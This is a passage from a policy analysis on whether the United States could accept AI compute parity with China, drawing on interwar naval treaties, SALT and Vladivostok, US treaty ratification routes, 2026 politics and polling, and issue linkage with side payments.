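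The Americans proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers for each country. At the average size the British wanted, about 8,000 tons, that would have given Britain 37 cruisers, roughly half the 70 it thought it needed. Seventy cruisers would have totalled 560,000 tons, and with the same allowance the United States could have built 56 of the largest type, which smaller British ships would have struggled to fight. William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, refused any parity that meant reducing the British fleet. The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement.

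In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more large cruisers, and later that year the Wall Street crash gave both governments a stronger reason to save money. They settled the dispute in the London treaty of 1930. Britain came down to 50 cruisers. The treaty allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers to Britain's 15 and allowed Britain more light cruisers, which brought the totals to 323,500 tons for the United States and 339,000 tons for Britain.

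The London treaty also let the United States replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which would have raised its total cruiser tonnage to Britain's 339,000. A ton of heavy cruiser therefore counted as about a ton and a half of light cruiser. Negotiators dividing compute equally might need a similar exchange rate between types of chip, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory.

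### How the Soviet Union overtook the United States

When President Johnson proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. It stopped at 1,054 in 1967, while the Soviets kept building. The Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) describes a memo on the Soviet build-up that Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Smith counted 900 Soviet launchers in 1968 and expected 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970. By his count, the American lead had shrunk to less than 1.2:1 the year before SALT began in November 1969.

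Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty limiting defences against missiles, and the other, the Interim Agreement, limited the missiles themselves for five years.

The Interim Agreement gives no number for land-based missiles. Its text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), only forbids both countries to start building new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The familiar totals come from a letter to Nixon in which the State Department (1972) reported that the United States had 1,054 launchers and none under construction. It estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including unfinished ones, which it could complete. A protocol to the agreement sets the numbers for submarines:

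| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | About 2,358 |
| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

To go above 656 or 740 submarine launchers, a country had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one, so the totals could not rise. The Soviet Union could have about 38% more launchers than the United States. (The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, gives the American submarine limit as 744, but the protocol says 710.)

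### Why Nixon and Kissinger accepted smaller numbers

The agreement counted launchers but not warheads, and the United States was far ahead in MIRVs, which are multiple warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. It planned to deploy 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine-launched Poseidons with about ten each, or more than 6,600 warheads on these two types. The Soviet Union did not successfully test a MIRV until August 1973. Until it deployed them, its 2,358 launchers could hit at most about 2,358 separate targets.

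The agreement also left out bombers, American aircraft based in Europe, and the missile submarines of Britain and France. The United States had 576 bombers in 1969, several times as many as the Soviet Union. The Soviet government declared that it could add submarines if America's NATO allies did, but the United States rejected this claim. A Chinese negotiator could make a similar claim about data centres in countries allied with the United States.

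Nixon had no new launchers to give up. The State Department told him that the United States could still replace older missiles with Minuteman IIIs and Poseidons, and the next class of missile submarine, Trident, would not be ready until after the agreement expired. The Soviets had added about 180 land-based launchers a year since 1968, counting those still under construction. At that rate they would have had roughly 2,500 by 1977. The agreement was therefore worse for the United States than equal limits would have been, but better than what it could expect without a deal.

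Nixon and Kissinger also wanted an agreement for political reasons. It was part of détente, their strategy of easing tensions with Moscow, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the American negotiator Paul Nitze.

The United States found the inequality easier to accept because the agreement held it to lower numbers for only five years. Two weeks before the signing, the American delegation warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the treaty on missile defences if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years.

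### Senator Jackson's objection

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who favoured high defence spending, did not think better technology made up for fewer missiles. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as saying that "you cannot freeze technology" and that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers." The Soviets could learn to build MIRVs, but the agreement would stop the Americans from adding launchers in response.

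Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union" (quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress*). The request did not bind Nixon, but a permanent treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Arms Control Wonk argues that Jackson had made himself the judge of whether later agreements met his standard.

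Events soon supported Jackson's argument about technology. The Soviet Union first tested a MIRV successfully eleven months after the vote. Its new missiles could also carry much heavier loads than American ones, and therefore more or larger warheads. By 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, feared that these missiles would be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

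### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

American officials agreed that the next treaty should be equal but disagreed about what it should equalize. Kissinger asked whether they meant the ability to strike first, the ability to strike back, the number of launchers and warheads, or the ability to destroy the other country. Schlesinger wanted each side's missiles to be able to carry roughly the same total weight. Kissinger doubted that the Soviets would agree.

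In October 1974 Brezhnev offered a ten-year limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He described the extra 200 as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. American plans required only 1,976, and Kissinger told President Ford that the difference would give the Soviets no meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the likely political reaction at home.

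Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November and agreed on equal limits. Each country could have a combined total of 2,400 intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) gives the same figures in its account of the written record of the deal. According to the Ford Library, Ford announced "firm and equal limits" well below the forces expected without an agreement.

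The Soviet Union and the United States each gave up a lead. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers to America's 2,200 when the second round of talks began, and it dropped its demand for compensation for the British and French missiles. The United States was ahead in MIRVs. In June 1974 Nixon had proposed allowing 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, but Ford accepted the same number for both.

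The high ceiling also made equality easier to accept, because it allowed the United States 424 more launchers than Ford's government planned to have. In 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had argued that equal totals were worth having even at 2,500 launchers, which was more than the United States then had, and were much better than an agreement that allowed the Soviets more. By the same reasoning, American officials might prefer generous equal quotas for compute to any deal that made them close data centres. But such quotas would also leave China room to catch up.

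The two governments needed almost five more years to turn the Vladivostok terms into the SALT II treaty. They disagreed about whether the total should include cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called the Backfire, which Moscow said it had not equipped for intercontinental missions.

### Parity as a way to compete

A country can accept equal limits in one area because it expects to win in another. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments have often used arms control to gain an advantage, as well as to save money or prevent war. In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The Interim Agreement partly fits this aim, because it limited the number of launchers, which the Soviets were increasing, but not warheads or accuracy, in which the Americans led.

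Maurer's main example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build. They wanted twelve sites. But in August 1969 the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate to approve money for the initial phase. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for no more than two sites, and began to favour a treaty that limited the Soviets to the same number.

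When the Americans later believed that Congress would fund four missile defense sites, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviets refused, and Nixon settled for two each. The treaty allowed research and some testing to continue, so Laird and Packard could hope to use the American advantage later. The United States expected to lead in missile defense but accepted equality because Congress would not pay for the lead.

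Coe and Vaynman cite Cameron (2018), who argues that beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to pursue arms control. They reply that even a government that believes in superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so such beliefs alone cannot prevent a deal. That reply is reasonable for a treaty that preserves superiority, such as one that freezes the compute ratio, but it doesn't apply to parity, which would end the American lead.

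### Why the compute lead is different

In these cases the leading power faced a rival that had nearly caught up, had already overtaken it or could afford to outbuild it:

| Subject of the limit | Balance before the deal | What the United States or Britain expected without a deal | Limit accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Britain ahead of the United States, about 1.2:1 by the tonnage each could keep | A race Britain could not afford | Equality |
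| Missile launchers, 1972 | Soviet Union ahead of the United States, about 1.4:1 | More Soviet building | About 1.4:1 in the Soviet Union's favour |
| Missiles and bombers, 1974 | Soviet Union ahead of the United States, about 1.1:1 | More Soviet building | Equality |
| AI compute, if the United States accepted parity | United States ahead of China, about 10:1 | A similar or larger lead | None negotiated |

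In the Washington treaty, Britain accepted parity only with the United States, the country that could have outbuilt it. Japan had to settle for 60% of the British limit. Britain had also refused Germany parity before 1914, when it could still stay ahead. But Britain feared Germany and Japan more than it feared the United States, so the ability to build was not the only difference between these cases. The sample of agreements is also small and leaves out most of the occasions when a leading power refused to negotiate.

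China's position in compute is closer to Japan's in 1922 than to America's that year, since American forecasters expect Chinese chip production to stay far behind. Keeping the lead also burdens Washington less than it burdened Britain, because companies pay for most American data centres and expect to profit from them. These precedents therefore give little reason to expect Washington to accept parity while it is ten times ahead. That could change if Chinese factories advanced much faster than forecast, or if American leaders decided that a race to build more powerful AI was too dangerous to be worth winning.

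The history gives more support to unequal deals. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, dispute the common view that countries must be roughly equal in a capability before they will limit it, and urge Washington to study agreements with unequal terms. SALT I was such an agreement, and the country with the better technology accepted the lower limits.

An American president could defend equal compute quotas as Nixon defended having fewer missiles, by citing other advantages, in this case better AI models and the data centres of allied countries. But the lead in models may not last any longer than the lead in MIRVs did, and a senator who shared Jackson's views would ask what advantage the United States would have left once Chinese models caught up.

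## Whether American politics would permit compute parity

A president who agreed with Beijing on equal compute quotas would still have to win approval for them at home, where 34 senators can block a treaty. Parity would also end a tenfold American lead over China. Yet most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and some AI company leaders agree.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a move that is sensible at one may be ruinous at the other. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals its institutions would approve, and two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. Approval can take forms other than a parliamentary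 vote, and one of Putnam's examples is the Japanese military's role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US president would let China have up to 20% of the two countries' combined compute (a 4:1 American lead), but the Senate would approve no more than 15% (5.7:1). If Beijing insists on at least 17%, the two presidents could agree on 18%, but the Senate would reject it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the government breaks its promise when it is unable to keep it, rather than because it decided to cheat. Beijing would still suffer, especially if it had already let inspectors into its data centres.

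A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If Beijing would settle for 10%, the Senate's limit gives the president a reason to refuse anything above 15%. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was fair, since the Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than needed. But American negotiators would gain from giving such a warning even if it were false, so Chinese negotiators may not believe them when they say the Senate would never accept parity.

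Foreign demands sometimes strengthen one side of a domestic argument. At the 1978 Bonn summit, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Some of his economic officials already wanted this, and American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press harder for a cut in oil imports. Putnam thinks the deal needed both the foreign pressure and the domestic supporters. Americans who want to slow AI for their own reasons could use a Chinese offer in the same way, since their opponents usually reply that China would race ahead. However, the governments pressing Carter were allies, and few senators would want to be seen doing what Beijing asked.

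### Four ways to make the promise

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, explains that American law recognises treaties and executive agreements. In practice a president has four routes: a treaty, an executive agreement with the approval of Congress, an executive agreement without it, or matching policies that two governments adopt without any agreement.

For a treaty, the president signs the text and sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings. Two-thirds of the senators present must then approve it before the president can ratify it. A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in both houses, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Nixon used this route for the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles. A sole executive agreement needs only the president, who must already have the legal power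 to carry it out. For arms control, a 1961 law restricts this route by forbidding the executive branch to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a chip in a commercial data centre, such as one of Amazon's, is an armament under this law.

Governments can also act in parallel without signing an agreement. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later.

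| Route | Who must approve | What it could bind | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The United States under international law, and companies once Congress passes a law | By giving notice, probably without a vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses and the president | The United States, and companies if the same law caps their chips | By leaving the agreement, though the law would stand until Congress repealed it |
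| Sole executive agreement | The president | The executive branch, within its existing powers | By announcement |
| Parallel policies | The president, or Congress where a policy needs a law | Nothing under international law | By changing the policy |

Compute would be harder to limit than missiles because companies own most American AI chips, whereas the government owned the missiles it gave up. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A president who ordered companies to switch off data centres would face a similar lawsuit. Even a treaty would probably need a separate law. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that applied it to American companies.

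Under current law, the president can loosen chip export controls without asking Congress. Acting alone, he could therefore help China's compute grow toward parity, but he would struggle to hold American companies to their quota.

Leaving an international agreement is easier than making one. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice, without asking the Senate, that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty on missile defences. According to Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, Congress and the executive have long debated the proper procedure. Commitments can also change quickly. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

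The nuclear deal with Iran survived in Congress in September 2015 because a minority of 42 senators blocked a vote on rejecting it. Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018. A compute deal made in the same way might also start with the support of only 42 senators, but Beijing would know that it could end with the next election. An act of Congress capping American data centres would reassure Beijing most, since a new president could not repeal it alone.

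### Where Trump stands

Trump's public statements leave room for safety rules but hardly any for parity. On 13 September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. He argued that winning the race would itself help to deal with the dangers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

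Before his summit with Xi, Trump ruled out new AI guardrails with China. He wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that days after the summit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

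Trump's tone changed after the November midterms. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But he worried that regulation could drop America to "a deep second position" because, he said, China had none. Taken literally, he was objecting to limits that bind only Americans, whereas equal quotas would bind both countries and leave neither in second place. However, he was answering a question about domestic safeguards, and eleven days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

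Even the narrow understanding from Shenzhen in November, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, remains vague. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

### Congress before and after the midterms

The outgoing Congress has spent two years debating how strictly to limit China's access to chips, but has hardly debated limiting America's. In December 2025 it dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The next month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China as it can with arms sales. That bill and the Chip Security Act are both still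 undecided.

These bills matter for parity because China could not make enough chips to fill an equal quota for many years. If Congress could veto chip sales, it could make an equal quota worthless to Beijing without voting on the quota itself. The House China committee, whose chair proposed holding China to 10% of American compute, would presumably want to use such a veto.

Republicans lost the House, the Senate and statewide offices in some conservative states in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that hold hearings on any agreement, and the Democratic House will decide whether the China committee continues. But the Democrats' Senate majority could be as small as 51 seats, the minimum they need because a Republican vice-president breaks ties. With 51 seats, they would need 16 Republicans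 to approve a treaty even if every Democrat supported it.

Democrats are not reliable supporters of parity either. The Biden administration introduced the broad controls on AI chips in 2022, and Democrats have backed the bills to tighten them. The new majority might well prefer strict safety rules at home and strict limits on chip sales to China.

The election was not a vote on AI either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and that Democrats led 51% to 39%. But voters were also judging the economy and a war with Iran. Data centres became an issue in some major races, but residents who don't want one nearby could support a cap on compute without any interest in China.

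### Companies, unions and campaigners

Nobody has asked companies, unions or churches to take sides on a compute ratio, so their likely positions must be inferred from their interests and their statements on related questions.

Nvidia has argued for years that it should be free to sell to China, and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Its interest in parity would depend on the level of the quotas. China would need roughly 13 million more H100-equivalents, worth about $400 billion at 2025 prices, to match America's present stock. Nvidia could earn a great deal if the deal let it supply them. But equal quotas at that level would also stop its American customers, who are its main market, from expanding. A low cap would be worse for Nvidia than the present rules.

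Cloud companies have different interests. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for chips. A cap on compute at today's levels would protect cloud companies from new competitors and raise the value of the chips they own. They would probably still oppose it, because they are spending heavily in the expectation of growth. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because they would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out. A compute treaty that gave companies access to the Chinese market might similarly win over some of them.

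AI developers are more divided than chip makers. Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed. Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, reported Trump's refusal the next day. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead during a slowdown, so supporting one does not necessarily mean supporting parity. Other people in the industry oppose strict rules. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the campaign fund Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026.

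Unions could divide over a ceiling on compute. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, began a campaign in October 2025 for AI rules that protect workers. But members of construction unions get work building data centres, and a ceiling would end some of that work, even if it helped truck drivers and office staff.

The clearest support for limits comes from safety campaigners and their allies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; retired Admiral Mike Mullen; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. This unusually wide coalition agreed on a ban for everyone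 but did not address how to divide chips. Two of the few organisations that have discussed the division, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project, accept that the United States would lose much of its lead.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Large majorities want AI to slow down. Support shrinks when a question mentions falling behind another country:

| Poll in 2026 | What it asked | Result |
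|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults, published 8 October | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, US adults, published 30 September | Whether to require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | What American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
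| *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters, 15–16 September | Whether safety or innovation matters most | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Politico, published 16 September | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Divided |

The AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and the Quinnipiac figures come from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. *Trump and AI* (2026) is weaker evidence because it used an online panel and its results do not name the pollster.

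*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Politico poll, in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They still split over whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. The contrast with Quinnipiac's 86% suggests that mentioning rivals greatly affects people's answers. But Quinnipiac also asked about safety standards, which are a milder policy than a slowdown. Only an experiment that varied nothing except the mention of China could measure its effect.

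Americans rate competing with China as less important than other goals when they can rate each separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers, as Labow (2026) also reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. A president could take this as permission to put safety first, though people who rate both goals highly have not said which they would give up.

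These results don't cover parity or how people would respond if China had to slow down too. A mutual limit removes the fear that the United States will fall behind by slowing down alone, but parity would still let China catch up. The closest question comes from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They asked whether the United States should cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They also asked whether it should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China. On average, people weakly agreed with both.

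That answer is more consistent than it looks, because a country can limit some uses of AI and compete in others. Still, it suggests that voters would have weak opinions on parity and would look to politicians they trust for guidance. However, the survey predates ChatGPT by four years, and "some" advantages could mean far less than a tenfold lead in chips.

### Could any president concede parity?

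The case that no president could agree to compute parity rests mostly on the Senate. In 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required American cuts but set no new limits for developing countries, including China. If parity were set at today's American stock, both countries would have limits, but only the United States would have to stop adding compute immediately. A senator could call that unfair in the same way.

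In 1972 Senator Jackson won an amendment asking that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Equal compute quotas would meet that standard, which suggests that American politics might permit parity. But Jackson was arguing for equality with a rival that was ahead in launchers, and his successors would be asked to give up a lead.

"No president could" is therefore too strong if it refers to signing an agreement. A president could announce a parallel policy or an executive agreement, and might find 42 senators to defend it. The claim is much closer to the truth if it refers to a ratified treaty and a law capping American companies while the American lead is ten to one. Equal quotas far above today's American stock would be easier to pass because they would not limit American companies at first. An equal cap on training runs, which a president could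 present as a safety rule, would also be easier to pass.

Many people think a president known as a hawk would have a better chance of winning approval for parity. The idea is named after Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing. Voters who trusted him to oppose communism also trusted him not to give too much away. The Senate's record on arms treaties gives the idea some support. The Senate approved Reagan's 1987 missile treaty 93 to 5, while Carter's SALT II never came to a vote. But Reagan's treaty also required larger cuts from the Soviet Union, and SALT II stalled partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

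*The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study that combines a formal model with historical cases, accepts the logic of the Nixon example but argues that dovish presidents can overcome their reputation, for instance by making deals with other politicians. Obama's New START treaty fits this argument well. He promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the treaty in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. A Democratic president might similarly offer senators more money for military AI or missile defence in return for a compute treaty, although Beijing could see that spending as undoing the treaty's concessions.

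Trump talks about winning, but hawks in his own party have criticised him for selling H200s to China, so they might not accept his word that parity was safe. His voters may be easier to persuade. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% were unsure. 73% of them also put safety ahead of innovation. If Trump told them he had made China accept the same limit as America, many would probably believe him.

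The new Senate might help. Nixon and Reagan both won approval for their agreements from Democratic Senates, where Republicans had reason to support their own president and the majority already favoured arms control. Democrats in 2027 might instead deny Trump a success before the next presidential election, and their support for chip controls gives them a respectable reason to do so. The larger difficulty is that Trump has given no sign of wanting parity, even if, as a hawk, he could win support for it.

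### What a serious AI incident might change

An accident or attack could widen the range of compute agreements that American politics would permit. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and in September 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a partial ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the crisis gave momentum to an existing proposal. Today's rival governments have not discussed a comparable text for compute.

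The American response to an AI incident would depend largely on who seemed to be at fault. If an American company lost control of its own AI, Congress might regulate American companies without involving China. If people used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, senators would more likely demand tighter export controls than offer equal quotas. Americans already worry more about misuse than loss of control. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. An incident in which both countries clearly lost control of similar systems would make the best case for a mutual limit. But the facts of such an incident are also the least likely to be clear, since each government would have reason to hide its part.

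Fear of AI is also already widespread. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans are concerned that future systems could threaten human survival, yet neither party has proposed compute parity. An incident might matter more by making AI the issue people vote on than by changing their opinions.

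## Compensation for accepting a smaller quota

A government that would reject a compute ratio on its own might accept it if it got something in return. The side that gains more can offer a side payment, such as money or technology. The two sides can also use issue linkage, which combines separate issues in one bargain so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. Japan accepted its smaller battleship quota in 1922 partly because the United States promised not to fortify its western Pacific bases.

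### When a second subject creates a deal

In the earlier worked example, Beijing expected China to reach 30% of the two countries' combined compute without a deal, and Washington expected it to reach 5%. If a deal saved each side the equivalent of 15 points, they could agree on any Chinese share from 15% to 20%. But if Congress would approve only the frozen ratio of 10:1, China would get 9%, which is 6 points below the least Beijing would accept and 11 points below the most Washington would accept. A side payment from Washington to Beijing worth between 6 and 11 points would make the 9% share acceptable to both.

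This works only because the deal already creates enough value to divide. If the deal saved each side just 10 points, Beijing would want a share of at least 20% and Washington would allow it at most 15%. A payment of 5 points would lower Beijing's demand to 15%, but it would also lower Washington's limit to 10%. To close the gap, Washington has to give up something worth at least 5 points more to Beijing than to itself. Giving up something worth 8 points to Beijing and 2 to Washington would lower Beijing's demand to 12% and Washington's limit to 13%, so they could agree on a Chinese share of 12% or 13%.

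Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economic theory of exchange to argue that linking issues can benefit both sides if each gives way on the issue it cares about less. They observed that in most well-known cases of linkage, a country was instead using its strength in one area to get its way in another.

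Adding a subject to a negotiation can also destroy a deal, as James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983). Suppose Beijing would accept a quota of at least 15% and Washington would allow at most 20%. Washington then demands a concession over Taiwan that Beijing values at 10 percentage points of quota and Washington values at only 4. Beijing now needs at least 25%, and Washington will allow at most 24%. Carraro and Marchiori note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) that the early work on linkage also stressed the extra burden of negotiating two subjects together.

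### What past bargains show

Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) examined negotiations over European alliances from 1860 to 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. It included failed negotiations as well as successful ones, because signed treaties alone can't show whether such offers help. In a later study of weak states located between rivals, Poast found that their allies broke fewer promises when the alliance treaty also covered trade.

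Allies usually want each other to prosper, though. A trade concession that makes China richer might worry Washington for the same reason that extra Chinese chips would, so Poast's result probably overstates how much linkage could help secure a compute deal.

Linkage can also change who lobbies a government. Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) studied American talks with Japan and Europe over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Japan and Europe opened their farm markets more when a formal agenda tied agriculture to industrial goods, because manufacturers seeking export markets then had a reason to oppose the farmers.

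Even when each government wants what the other offers, a deal can be hard to carry out. In 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War, and Prime Minister Sato privately promised to limit Japanese textile exports. Sato could not get Japan's textile industry to agree, and Japan accepted limits only in October 1971, after Nixon threatened to impose them. Nixon refused to link trade to security in talks with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, even though they posed a similar threat to American textile makers.

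### If the payment stops

A payment spread over many years is only a promise. Suppose the two governments sign at the frozen ratio and Washington promises Beijing a payment worth 8 points. China cancels its new chip factories to comply, so if it left the deal later it could reach only 20% of the combined compute instead of 30%. The table gives the value of each outcome to each government by its own forecast, using the same invented numbers and savings of 15 points each:

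| Outcome | Value to Beijing | Value to Washington |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Deal with the payment | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Deal after Washington stops paying | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| China leaves after cancelling its factories | 0.20 | At least 0.95 |

Once the factories are gone, Washington gains by stopping the payment, and even without it Beijing does better by staying in the agreement than by leaving. Beijing can foresee this, so it would sign only if it thought the payment had at least a 75% chance of continuing.

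The result changes if China keeps its factories ready to build. China could then leave the agreement and get 0.30, which would reduce Washington's result from 0.98 to 0.95, so Washington has a reason to keep paying. But factories that China could restart quickly would also weaken the cap by making a breakout easier.

Two nuclear deals show how countries have responded when compensation stopped. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but it kept its existing reactor. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in late 2002, after accusing North Korea of a secret uranium programme, and within months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and restarted the reactor. Iran gave up more under its 2015 deal, shipping out nearly all its enriched uranium and removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges. After Trump restored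 sanctions in 2018, Iran kept to the limits for about a year, partly in the hope that European governments would make up for the lost trade.

### Payments that China might want

The possible payments to China differ in who bears the cost, how easily the payer could withdraw them and what they would do to the cap:

| Payment | Who pays | Could the payer take it back? | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
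| Relief from controls on chipmaking equipment | The United States and its allies, in lost leverage | Not the machines, though suppliers could stop servicing them | Weakens it most, because China could build beyond its quota |
| Guaranteed chip sales | Washington, in lost leverage, while American companies profit | Only future deliveries | None if every chip counts toward the quota |
| Cloud services | The same | Almost at once | Weakens it unless rented compute counts |
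| Access to AI models | American developers | Online access, but not copied weights | Lets China do more with the same chips |
| A share of economic gains | American companies or taxpayers | Before each instalment | Small, though money can pay for factories |
| Limits on military use of American compute | The American armed forces | Yes, perhaps secretly | None |
| Concessions outside AI | Whoever loses from them, such as protected industries or allies | Tariff cuts quickly, dismantled weapons slowly | None |

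Beijing probably wants chipmaking equipment most, since it would end China's dependence on foreign chips, but the equipment would also do the most to help China break the agreement. Guaranteed chip sales would make violations harder, because inspectors would have a record of every chip delivered and Chinese companies would have less need of Huawei's factories. They would probably appeal less to Beijing, which would have to trust Washington to keep the deliveries coming.

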